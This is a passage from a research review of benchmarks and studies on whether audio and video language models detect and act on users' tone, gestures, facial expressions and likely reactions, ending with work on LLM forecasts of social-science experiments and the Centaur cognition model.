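According to the everyday claim, a system that receives a trembling voice outputs whatever came after other trembling voices. In a cascade, the language model can't do even that, because the tremble never reaches it. A system that encodes sound could, but only if its encoder preserves tone. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes an encoder that lost much of it after training on single spoken words paired with their transcriptions. This training raised the encoder's score for recognising keywords by 76 points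 and lowered its score for emotions from 35% to 21%. Further training on a much smaller set of acted sentences, each spoken in several emotions, raised the emotion score to 51% and lowered the keyword score by only five points. The encoder could represent both words and tone, but the training on words had not required it to preserve tone.

### The LISTEN test

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested how far models rely on each kind of information. Their test, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion, in four conditions:

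- *Neutral words:* actors say things like "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotions.
- *Matching words:* the words and the voice express the same emotion.
- *Conflicting words:* they express different emotions, as in sarcastic remarks from television shows.
- *Wordless sounds:* the speaker only laughs, sighs or breathes audibly.

In the first three conditions, models received the transcript, the recording or both. One of the six models, Qwen3-Instruct, received only text. The table shows how often the other five chose the right emotion from the recording alone.

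| | Neutral words | Matching words | Conflicting words | Wordless sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0% | 36.6% | 38.5% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3% | 42.4% | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 30.7% | 35.8% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 37.6% | 36.9% | 15.7% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
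| Always the most common emotion | 16.9% | 26.5% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

All five models did worse on wordless sounds than someone who gave the most common answer every time. They also did worse than this baseline when the words conflicted with the tone of voice, though their scores there look respectable compared with random guessing.

A model can also score well because its favourite answers happen to be common ones. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy that a model would reach if it gave its usual mix of answers without regard to the recordings:

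expected accuracy = Σ p_i q_i,

where p_i is how often the model gives answer i and q_i is how often that answer is right. Suppose a model answers "neutral" 70% of the time and "angry" 30% of the time, when 20% of the clips are neutral and 40% are angry. It would be right 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 26% of the time without listening. For conflicting words, this baseline was 31.0% for Baichuan-Omni-1.5, which scored 36.0%, so the recordings helped it very little.

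However, the models could detect some emotion from tone. On neutral sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.9%, against a baseline of 12.8%. But words often interfered. When Qwen2.5-Omni received transcripts of the neutral sentences as well as the recordings, its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8%. Nothing in the transcripts contradicted the voice, so the model must have given too much weight to the words being unemotional. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved to 41.7% with both.

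### Newer results

Later tests have found larger differences between models. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested models on the same sentences spoken in seven styles, so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni identified the style in 53.7% of cases, compared with 22.6% for Chroma and 19.7% for Qwen2-Audio. Chroma labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing. Qwen2.5-Omni's answers changed with the tone of voice, even for a sentence about the weather.

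*Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) provides the best evidence that these systems do more than transcribe. It compared a model's accuracy on the original recording with its accuracy when a synthetic voice read out the same words. The difference shows how much the model gains from the original sound. Some questions were about the recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion, age or accent, and others were about details, such as which word the speaker stressed.

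| | Whole recording: accuracy | Gain from sound | Details: accuracy | Gain from sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 27.7 points | 75.4% | 26.4 points |
| Qwen3-Omni, the best open model | 59.9% | 18.4 points | 49.8% | 12.0 points |
| Average of 19 open models | 46.7% | 9.8 points | 33.5% | 3.1 points |

Gemini 3.1 Pro used much more than the words. The group of questions behind its 75.3% also covers things like background noise, so that figure doesn't measure how well the model recognises feelings.

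### Tone that the system encodes but doesn't use

Peng and colleagues also looked inside two of the open models, Gemma-4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. A probe at the fourth layer of Gemma-4 12B identified which of two stretches of speech was higher in pitch 97.9% of the time. When asked the same question, the model was right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. Unlike the model, the probe was trained on this task and given the boundaries between the two stretches. Extra training, mostly on question formats from the tests, also made a large difference to the models. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on details rose from 34.0% to 78.4%. But on seven emotion and sarcasm tasks whose format the training had not covered, Qwen's average score rose by 4.3 points and Gemma's fell by 4.1.

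Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, measured the gap between what models encode and what they use. They compared a model's answers in three situations: with only the transcript, with the recording, and with the transcript plus a written note about the tone. The share of the possible improvement that the recording achieves is

(recording − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript).

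If a model recognises 40% of angry sentences from transcripts, 52% from recordings and 80% with the note, the recordings add 12 points and the note adds 40, so the share is 30%. For telling questions from statements by intonation, the share was 36% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 31% for Phi-4, 30% for Audio Flamingo 3 and zero for DeSTA2.5. DeSTA2.5 answered "statement" every time unless the note gave the answer, although its activations separated questions from statements perfectly.

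Steering showed that such information can affect the answers. Shifting Qwen2.5-Omni's activations from "neutral" towards "angry" raised the share of angry recordings it recognised from 37% to 100%. But strong steering also made models mislabel recordings of the opposite kind, so it didn't simply make them more accurate.

### Acting on what a voice reveals

Users rarely ask a voice assistant to name their emotion, so it matters more whether tone changes what the system does. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash in simulated phone calls. In one call, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who insisted, in tears, that everything was fine. All four systems ended the call in all five runs, as they did when the caller was calm. In 19 of 20 runs,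 they also approved a bank transfer that a frightened customer had authorised.

When asked directly, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus identified the crying, frightened and sarcastic voices every time and never misjudged the calm or sincere versions. GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini were fairly reliable, but Qwen3.5 Omni Flash was not.

The systems did not use the information about the caller's state in these decisions, so that information did not amount to a user model in the sense used here. Instructions changed this in one scenario, where the researchers told the systems not to approve the transfer on the words alone if the customer's voice suggested pressure. Gemini then referred the frightened customer to staff in all five runs, GPT Realtime 2 and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus in four, and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash in two. Each system still approved the calm customer's transfer in four of five runs. A similar instruction hardly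 helped the crying caller, whom the systems kept on the line in only one of 20 runs.

These results could be unrepresentative because there were so few scenarios and runs. Mangla's test, VoxParity, covers 28 systems and 183 scenarios in which the words stay the same but the sound changes the right action. For example, a betting service should check the caller's age if the voice sounds like a child's. To pass, a system had to gain more from hearing a call than a cascade did. Eleven of the 23 systems that could be tested this way passed.

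Taken together, four of the leading systems (MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Qwen3.8-Omni, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash) acted on emotional voices much more than the cascade when their instructions included a rule for responding to them. Without such a rule, they showed no detectable gain over the cascade. After correctly identifying panic, gasping or grief, they went ahead with the routine request only 6% of the time, compared with 52% for quieter states such as confusion, resignation or slurred speech.

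About 20 volunteers showed the same pattern more weakly, at 7% and 26%, so some of the difference may come from the calls themselves. A system may also fail even when it has registered the caller's state. It may detect that someone sounds resigned but lack a rule that this should affect a payment. When Mangla gave Gemini 3.7 Flash both a written description of the voice and the missing rule, its success rate on emotional calls that originally had no stated rule rose from 40% to 83%.

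In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) at Hume AI, a voice AI company, had people rate how voice agents responded to users who agreed to something but sounded hesitant, afraid or reluctant. Across their tests of spoken replies, they found that some agents relied largely on the transcript.

The results for age are worse. Bartelds and colleagues had synthetic older voices read a small child's chatter about preschool, and told the systems to judge age by the voice. GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 runs, and the two Qwen systems did in nearly all of theirs. Gemini gave an adult's age in 19 runs. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) reports similar problems in a test of ten voice features, including age, emotion and speed, in which the words always suggested a wrong answer. GPT-4o Audio scored 8.6% and Qwen2.5-Omni 8.0%.

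### Actors, synthetic voices and loudness

All the neutral sentences in LISTEN came from collections of acted speech, so the right answer was the emotion the actor had tried to express. Bartelds and colleagues used synthetic voices, and so did Mangla, apart from some recordings of his own. Almost all of VoxParity's scored calls use a single synthetic voice. Listeners identified the intended cue in 78% of judgements, so some of the answers counted as right are debatable.

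But bad acting does not fully explain the reliance on words. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) tested three models on acted, conversational and spontaneous speech. Conflict between words and voice made errors more likely in all three kinds of speech. Simpler classifiers trained on the same features showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that the recordings contained enough information and the models combined it badly.

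Even if expressions reliably revealed what people feel, a correct label wouldn't show that a system has attributed a state of mind to the speaker. People call a violin melody sad without believing that the violin feels sad. Peng and Nuchged found that in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, some of the internal features that most influenced answers about emotion closely followed the loudness of the voice. A system that labels loud speech as angry will often be right about actors, but it is only classifying how they sound.

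A test for more than this could have a caller explain that she is shouting because a train is passing. A system that keeps track of her feelings should then stop treating her loudness as a sign of anger. In existing tests, the right answer rarely depends on such reasons. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tested models as judges of other systems' replies and found the models least reliable when the right reply depended on when and why a user's feelings had changed.

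### Pauses and interruptions

A voice also shows when someone is about to continue. If the tenant says "My landlord told me…" and pauses, a good listener waits. Many voice systems process speech only after the user's turn has ended, but "full-duplex" systems listen even while they are speaking. Full-Duplex-Bench is a common test for them. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) lists its recordings as 353 for pauses, 119 for finished turns, 200 for interruptions and 55 for backchannels, which are short signals of attention, such as "mm-hm", that a listener gives without taking over.

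*D2* (2026) reports results for two systems on this test. Qwen3-Omni-D2 responded to at least 99% of finished turns, taking 0.5 to 0.7 seconds on average, but it stayed silent during only 19% to 25.5% of pauses, depending on its settings. A program that started talking after every short silence would produce a similar pattern. BayLing-Duplex stayed silent during 72.2% of pauses, but it responded to only 85.7% of finished turns and took 5.6 seconds on average. A slow system stays silent during many pauses just because the user resumes before it responds.

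Neither result shows that the system could predict whether the user would go on. A system that handled both pauses and finished turns well, with short delays, would be predicting what the user does next. But it might base that prediction on pitch and grammar alone, without representing what the user wants to say.

A system also has to distinguish backchannels, such as "mm-hm", from attempts to interrupt. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems and found that they most often mistook other sounds for interruptions in casual conversation, where backchannels are common.

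Good timing is also weak evidence that a system has taken in what the user said. *EchoChain* (2026) points out that the first versions of Full-Duplex-Bench measure when a system stops and resumes, but not whether its next answer takes the interruption into account. Suppose the tenant interrupts to say that the landlord has already returned her deposit. If the system stops at once but then goes on explaining how to get the deposit back, its timing is perfect even though it has ignored what she said.

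## Video tests: faces, gestures and bystanders' reactions

On a video call, the tenant who says "it's fine" may also be rubbing her neck and looking away from the screen. To use these cues, a system has to notice the movements, know what they usually mean, and judge what they mean here, since she may be worried about her deposit or may have slept badly. *Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces Motion2Mind, a test that scores these abilities separately.

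### What gestures usually mean

Models did best on the usual meanings of nonverbal cues. Lee and colleagues tested these with text-only multiple-choice questions based on a 2018 body language dictionary by Joe Navarro, a former FBI agent. The dictionary covers 407 cues, many with several possible meanings. For crossed arms, the options include enthusiastic celebration, wanting to belong, and feeling insecure or threatened, which is the dictionary's answer. Other questions give the feeling and list gestures as options. GPT, Claude and Qwen models agreed with the dictionary about as often as people did, including four psychologists with counselling certificates.

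The questions were fairly easy, because the researchers chose wrong answers that were far in meaning from the right ones. The psychologists may also have been at a disadvantage, since they normally interpret gestures in context and had none here. But the result counts against the everyday claim. People write a great deal about crossed arms and averted eyes, and a network that learns to predict their writing can acquire general knowledge of body language without receiving a picture of a body.

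### Noticing a movement

For the other parts of the test, Lee and colleagues used four-second clips from films, sitcoms and reality shows. When models had to choose which of four movements a clip showed, they were right 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On a yes-or-no question about whether a particular movement appeared, a small model called InternVL3-2B scored 95.6%, higher than the experts' 89%, while OpenAI's o1 scored only 45%.

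Lee and colleagues suspect that the small model mostly answered "Appears". If so, the movement must have been present in nearly every question, and the score mainly reflects how often a model gave that answer. By the same reasoning, o1 probably gave it too rarely, since it picked the right movement out of four 64% of the time. The four-way scores are a better measure of how well models detect movements, although there is no human score to compare them with.

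Gaze direction is easier to score, because a person in a photograph is looking at a particular thing. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?*, tested 111 models and 65 people on photographs of varying difficulty. *Can Vision Language Models Follow Human* (Zhang, 2025), a short conference paper on the same ability, reports that only 20 models did better than chance. The accuracy of four of the best fell as the task got harder but varied only slightly with the wording of the question or the person in the picture. Zhang concluded that these models were doing something far from stochastic parroting. That seems reasonable, since a model that relied on associations between phrases should have been more sensitive to the wording, though working out where someone is looking is still behaviour reading.

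*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,208 clips, mostly of young children with their caregivers. Annotators watched the clips without sound, so the answers depend on what is visible. The table shows accuracy on the public part of the test.

| | Ages, place and main activity | Who attends to what, and what happens when | Actions and responses | Overall |
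|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.1% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 88.5% | 73.7% | 65.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.6% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.2% | 69.4% | 56.5% | 69.7% |

The models described the scene as well as humans did, but had more trouble with interactions between the people in it. Humans scored 93.2% at judging whether two people were attending to the same thing, while the best of these models scored 62.0%. A specialised gaze program with about a hundredth of Qwen's parameters scored 64.7%. Brief movements were also difficult. Median accuracy on questions about what was happening at a given moment was about 44% for actions shorter than a second and about 60% for those lasting five seconds or more.

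Models were generally better at identifying the cause of a reaction than at reporting how someone responded to an action. People answered 94% of the questions about responses correctly, compared with 59.6% for the best model. Huynh and colleagues suggest that an action could lead to many plausible responses, while a reaction has fewer plausible causes. But the clip shows the response, so the number of plausible responses should matter only to a system that fills in what usually happens next. If the models did that, it fits the everyday claim quite well. A simpler possibility is that many responses were too brief for the models to detect.

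Poor descriptions were part of the problem. When asked to describe a clip freely, Qwen3.5-9B mentioned only 11% of the details that annotators had recorded, often using phrases like "playing with toys". Further training on 485 clips from outside the test raised this to 23%. The same training did not improve the 27-billion-parameter version's score, which started at 24%.

### Movements that mean nothing

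In Motion2Mind's main task, a model received a clip, up to a minute of dialogue and the name of a movement, and had to choose what the movement revealed about the person. For some movements, annotators had decided that the right answer was nothing in particular. These are the scores of people and of models from 2024 and 2025:

| | Movements with a meaning | Movements without one | Reported total |
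|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 76.3% | 86.3% | 81.3% |
| Non-experts | 63.3% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 49.4% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.5% | 30.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.3% | 0.0% | 47.8% |

The totals for GPT-4o and the experts are not quite comparable. The experts' total is the plain average of their scores on the two kinds of movement, so both kinds must have had equal weight. GPT-4o's total is possible only if about 83% of its questions were about movements with a meaning. With equal weights, it would have scored 57%, so the real gap between GPT-4o and the experts is wider than the gap between their totals.

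When a movement did mean something, GPT-4o interpreted it slightly better than the non-experts. It scored lower overall only because it found meanings where the annotators saw none. In one clip, o1 took someone sitting forward as a sign that they intended to show empathy.

This kind of error would be more serious in ordinary life, where most movements presumably mean very little. Suppose only 10 of a user's 100 movements during a call reveal anything. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would interpret six or seven of those correctly and read meaning into about 46 of the other 90. An expert would get about eight right and read meaning into about 12 of the other 90. A user model built from GPT-4o's interpretations would consist mostly of feelings the user never had.

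Training on text may encourage the habit. A novelist usually mentions that a woman touched her neck because it tells the reader something, and leaves out the hundreds of times she moved for no reason. A network trained on such text would learn to treat any movement someone mentions as meaningful. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they did mention a movement in their question and then ask what it meant.

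Models can also miss connections between people. When Huynh and colleagues asked whether one person had responded to another, models recognised only 54% to 57% of the real responses between a child and an adult, and 39% to 40% of those between two children or two adults. *FriendBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell if two people already know each other. Models needed more evidence than people did before answering yes, as if strangers were more common, although the test contained equal numbers of strangers and pairs who knew each other.

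### Predicting the next line of dialogue

Motion2Mind also includes a task in which the model chooses what someone says after a movement. On this task o1 scored 95.7%, ahead of the experts at 90.0% and the non-experts at 83.3%. But it correctly identified what the movements meant only 62.5% of the time.

The likely reason is that o1 received the surrounding script with one line missing. Filling a gap in a dialogue is close to what language models learn in pre-training, and the conversation often makes the missing line fairly obvious. If one character asks "Are you coming or not?", the next line probably answers the question, regardless of the characters' gestures. Some of the scripts may also have been in the training data, since the clips came from popular channels. GPT-4o scored only 67.9% with the same input, so o1's reasoning before it answers probably helped too. Running the test without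 the video would show how much the movements contributed.

The result is a very accurate forecast of a person's reaction, but it is no evidence that o1 worked out the character's feelings from the character's body.

### Will this person approach the robot?

People's behavior also reveals what they are about to do. Robots in public places have to decide whom to engage with, and *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) applies models that process images and text to this decision. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi, 2026) tests how well such models can predict whether someone will use a robot.

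The robot stood still and held a tray. In 25 of 100 clips, the person went on to take something from the tray or put something on it, and the clip ended about a second before. In the other 75, the person didn't use the tray, and the clip stopped about a second before the person came closest to the robot. The researchers scored the predictions with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

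where precision is the share of "yes" predictions that came true and recall is the share of actual tray users that the predictor identified. Someone who says yes every time has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.40.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from video | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| People, from a moving stick figure | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
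| Qwen3.5-35B, from one close-up picture | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, from video | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, from video | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, from video | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Saying yes every time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

With video, the models did little better than someone who always says yes. Their written reasoning suggests why. It often reduced the question to whether the person was coming closer, which is behaviour reading with a single crude cue. People who watched the video could also use where the person was looking, whether their hands were full and whether they were slowing down. Even when people saw only a stick figure in a still scene, they did as well as the best model.

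Oddly, some models did better with a single close-up picture than with video. The researchers had shrunk the 360-degree video to 960 by 480 pixels but cut the close-up from a recording with four times as many pixels in each dimension, so a glance at the tray may have been visible only in the close-up. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.52 when it received both. But only 25 people used the tray, so differences this small mean little, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

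### Onlookers' faces

In the Cornell study *Bad Idea or Good Prediction?* (2026), Maria Teresa Parreira, Wendy Ju and colleagues tested whether models can learn about a situation from the faces of people watching it. They first showed six models the situations themselves, such as a toddler carrying an overfull cup of coffee, and asked whether each would end well or badly. Infobae's *Del contexto a los gestos* (2026) reports that the best open model was right 70% of the time and the best closed one about 63%, which is close to the average person's score. When the models then had to make the same prediction from onlookers' faces, their accuracy fell to between 44.5% and 53.8%, and some gave the same answer for every video.

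These were older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The faces may also have contained less information than one would expect. In an earlier experiment with the same scenes, Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues (*Bad Idea, Right?*, 2024) used webcams to film people watching videos that stopped before the outcome, then asked them how they thought each situation would end. Classifiers trained on facial movements correctly identified what a new viewer expected only 51–55% of the time. Accuracy rose to 58–60% when the researchers kept only the 14 of 29 viewers who reacted visibly.

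The classifiers only had to detect what a viewer expected. Predicting the real outcome from a face should be harder, because some of the videos ended badly without warning, and a viewer's face can't show an ending the viewer doesn't foresee. A Russian news report, Rambler's *Исследование показало слабое место современных моделей ИИ*, states that people are much better than the models at judging from the faces, but it gives no figure. Without a human score, it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the models and how much to viewers who didn't show what they were thinking.

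### Using body signals in a joint task

Watching clips is easier in one respect than taking part, because a participant also has to act on what the other person does. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) put two computer-controlled characters in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contained a reward. One character knew which box held the reward and had to help or mislead the other. Both could move, turn and change their facial expression, and they could talk in three of the ten rounds. The box that opened at the end was the one the second character had come closest to.

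The researchers varied whether the informed character was supposed to consider the other's beliefs. A character that wants the reward for itself should move and look towards the wrong box if it thinks about its rival, but if it doesn't, it will walk straight to the right box, revealing where the reward is. The study tested 13 models, with 200 trials each. Telling the models to reason about the other character's beliefs did not reliably change their behaviour in the expected direction. Most failed to produce movements and glances that consistently pointed anywhere, and when the signals were clear, the second character usually didn't follow them. Several models tended to choose the same box regardless of what the other character did.

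A program with a purpose-built component for tracking beliefs succeeded in every condition, so the task was possible. But that program comes from an earlier project of Yan's. None of the ordinary models had more than 15 billion parameters, so the test provides little evidence about leading systems.

Images sometimes made the models perform worse. One of the InternVL models gave clearer signals without images, and removing them made almost no difference to MiniCPM. The models also received a structured description of where everything was, so they could often do without the picture. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment with a similar result. Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model for robots, identified social attributes with 38.2% accuracy from text alone and 34.2% when it also received a still frame. Transcripts similarly distracted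 some voice models.

### Models from late 2026

Many of the models in these experiments were old or small, so their scores don't show what the best systems can do now. Results from the most recent tests are mixed. *Social Signal Bench* (November 2026) asks models to detect ten signals in video, including confusion, skepticism, stress and disagreement. The best of six leading models, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 40.9 on a measure that accounts for how strong the evidence for each signal is. Five of the six models scored within 1.3 points of each other.

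The best models, which had the pictures, scored 41 out of 100. Four people who heard only the sound from 391 of the video clips scored about the same, 40.6. A perfect score is the wrong standard for the models, since these signals are often ambiguous to people too.

*LUDIUS* (2026), another November test, covers everyday encounters between people and robots. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall scores. Across the best models from six providers, the average pass rate was 87.4% for remembering things about a person and adapting to them, but only 66.1% for theory of mind, where pass rates ranged from 26.7% to 86.7%. LUDIUS tests social skills as a whole, so these figures don't separately measure how well models read gestures or faces.

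*PsycheMME* (2026) tests several abilities separately on social videos. All eight commercial models scored above 88% on grounding (what the video shows), but they differed more in judging what someone needed, when to act and what to do. Gemini 3.6 was less than half a point ahead of Gemini Pro on grounding but almost 13 points ahead on choosing an action. Older models showed a similar pattern in *SocialReasonBench* (2026). GPT-4o recognised people's intentions in 85% of cases but was right only half the time about what would have happened if events had gone differently. People scored between about 85% and 93% on every type of question.

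AI systems therefore now have more trouble working out what a picture implies about a particular person than seeing what is in it, at least when a movement lasts long enough. A user model depends most on that inference about the person.

### Who decides what a face means?

All these scores depend on an answer key, and the key for feelings is open to dispute. In a 2019 review of research on facial expressions, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that facial movements do not reliably reveal emotions. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance. But they express the same emotion in many ways, depending on culture, situation and person, and a scowl often has nothing to do with anger.

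In webcam recordings of people watching risky situations, the muscles that raise the cheeks and pull up the corners of the mouth were, on average, more active when viewers expected a bad ending. Some viewers went from surprise to amusement, smiling and shaking their heads. A system that treated smiles as a sign that all was well would often have misread these faces.

If a face doesn't settle what someone feels, a test scored against other people's interpretations measures agreement with those people. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) developed a system that uses a multimodal model to recognise the emotions of people working with a robot. According to Telkom University's *visual language models train robots to read human emotions* (2026), the model's labels were similar to those of volunteers who watched the interaction, but matched the participants' own reports of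 their feelings much less well. The volunteers presumably made some of the same mistakes as the model, so a test based on their labels would have marked those mistakes as correct.

The problem is worse in Motion2Mind. Annotators had to choose meanings from Navarro's dictionary, and an AI model had written the first descriptions of the movements. Many of the people in the clips were actors, whose gestures are meant to be understood. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists still debate what such gestures mean and that meanings vary between cultures. The experts scored 76.3% on meaningful movements, so even trained people often disagreed with the answer key. The finding about over-interpretation is somewhat more reliable, because the experts and the annotators mostly agreed on which movements meant nothing.

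Asking people what they felt means observers don't have to guess, but people can misremember their feelings or prefer not to admit them. The robot with the tray avoids both problems because the correct answer is whether the person used it. A forecast of someone's reactions is also supposed to predict behaviour. But one person may walk past the tray because she didn't notice it, and another because she is afraid of the robot. A system could correctly predict that both would walk past without distinguishing their reasons, and it then couldn't predict which of them might come back after a friendly greeting.

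## Studies of live use: foreseeing and adjusting to people's reactions

When a chatbot helps the tenant with her letter, the best reply depends on how she would react to it. If a page of housing law would make her stop reading, the chatbot should put the practical advice first. Researchers can test whether a system foresees such reactions by asking it to predict them, or by checking whether its replies change depending on who receives them.

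### Predicting the results of experiments

In a typical survey experiment, researchers choose at random who reads a message, then measure its effect by comparing the average answers of those who read it and those who didn't. In recorded conversations, comforting words can seem to cause crying, because people say them to someone who is already upset. Choosing readers at random avoids this problem.

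*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4 could predict such effects. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report in the German newspaper taz, the model received each study's design and answer scales, along with profiles of invented participants listing their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and worldview. GPT-4 simulated their answers, and the researchers compared the averages. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. The final version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 and covers 70 American experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. On a separate set of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled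 expert forecasts.

In the working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, whose results GPT-4 could not have read during training. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) selected 39 papers by when their results seem to have become public, but acknowledges that some results may have entered a model's training data anyway. It is safer to make the forecast before the data exist, as in a study that TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes.

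A high correlation can hide large errors, though. According to Bickley, an economist who commented on the *Nature* paper, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as big as the real ones. One can compare such forecasts with those of someone who always predicts no effect at all:

skill = 1 − Σ(predicted − actual)² / Σ(actual)².

Suppose three messages have effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, but the model's skill is zero because each prediction is off by as much as the effect itself. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, calculated skill for 156 comparisons from the *Nature* archive. GPT-4 scored 0.10. When they shrank its predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies, its skill rose to 0.66.

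They also counted how often a prediction was demonstrably within a fifth of a standard deviation of the human effect. GPT-4's predictions met this standard 58 times, while always predicting zero met it 72 times. Still, GPT-4 met it in 16 comparisons where predicting zero did not, and a simulation that ignored the messages would have done so only once or twice. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained real information about which messages work better, but they were badly wrong about the size of the effects.

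In another test, Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in two experiments about climate change. In one, some people learned that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. This shifted human participants' beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations, but shifted those of Claude's simulated participants by only 0.065. The effect on simulated participants did vary in the right direction with what they had believed beforehand. Each one answered both with and without the message, so a fixed way of answering for that type of person can't explain the difference between the two sets of answers. It could still explain why some simulated participants changed more than others, because people with different beliefs also differed in their other answers.

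To adapt to a user, a system has to foresee how people's reactions differ. If a message moves everyone by the same amount, the system has no reason to word it differently for the tenant and her landlord. The forecasts are weakest at predicting these differences. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that GPT-4's predictions in work by Hewitt and colleagues correlated poorly with differences in effects between demographic groups, and with the results of field experiments. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another.

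Models may encode more about such differences than they use in their answers. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang probed models for the opinions of 22 demographic groups. Estimates read from the models' activations matched the groups' real answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own output did. The study covered opinions rather than reactions, but the gap resembles the one in voice models between the tone they encode and the tone they act on.

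### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to predict people's choices. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into plain text, covering more than ten million choices by 60,092 participants. They trained Llama 3.1 70B further on these transcripts, counting only its errors in predicting what the participants chose. Most of the tasks involve learning or decision-making, such as working out which of two slot machines pays better.

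The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tested on experiments absent from the training data. The table shows the average error per choice, using the same logarithmic measure as in pre-training. The last column is for models that psychologists built for each task.

| | Centaur | Llama without this training | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
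| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

An error of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. Those models are far simpler, but they come from decades of research on exactly these tasks.

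A forecast of someone's next choice can rely heavily on their previous choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat the psychologists' models even when its input contained no description of the task, but that without the history of choices it did worse than them on some tasks. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports similar tests on four tasks. When the input contained only the choices, Centaur still did better than the psychologists' models on two of the four. It did better on all four when the researchers replaced the instructions with an order always to choose the letter J. The critics conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand instructions.

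The instruction to choose J is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transcripts showed people who were not choosing J every time, and a good forecaster would soon have stopped relying on the instruction. Centaur also did significantly better with the real instructions than with any altered version, so it did use them.

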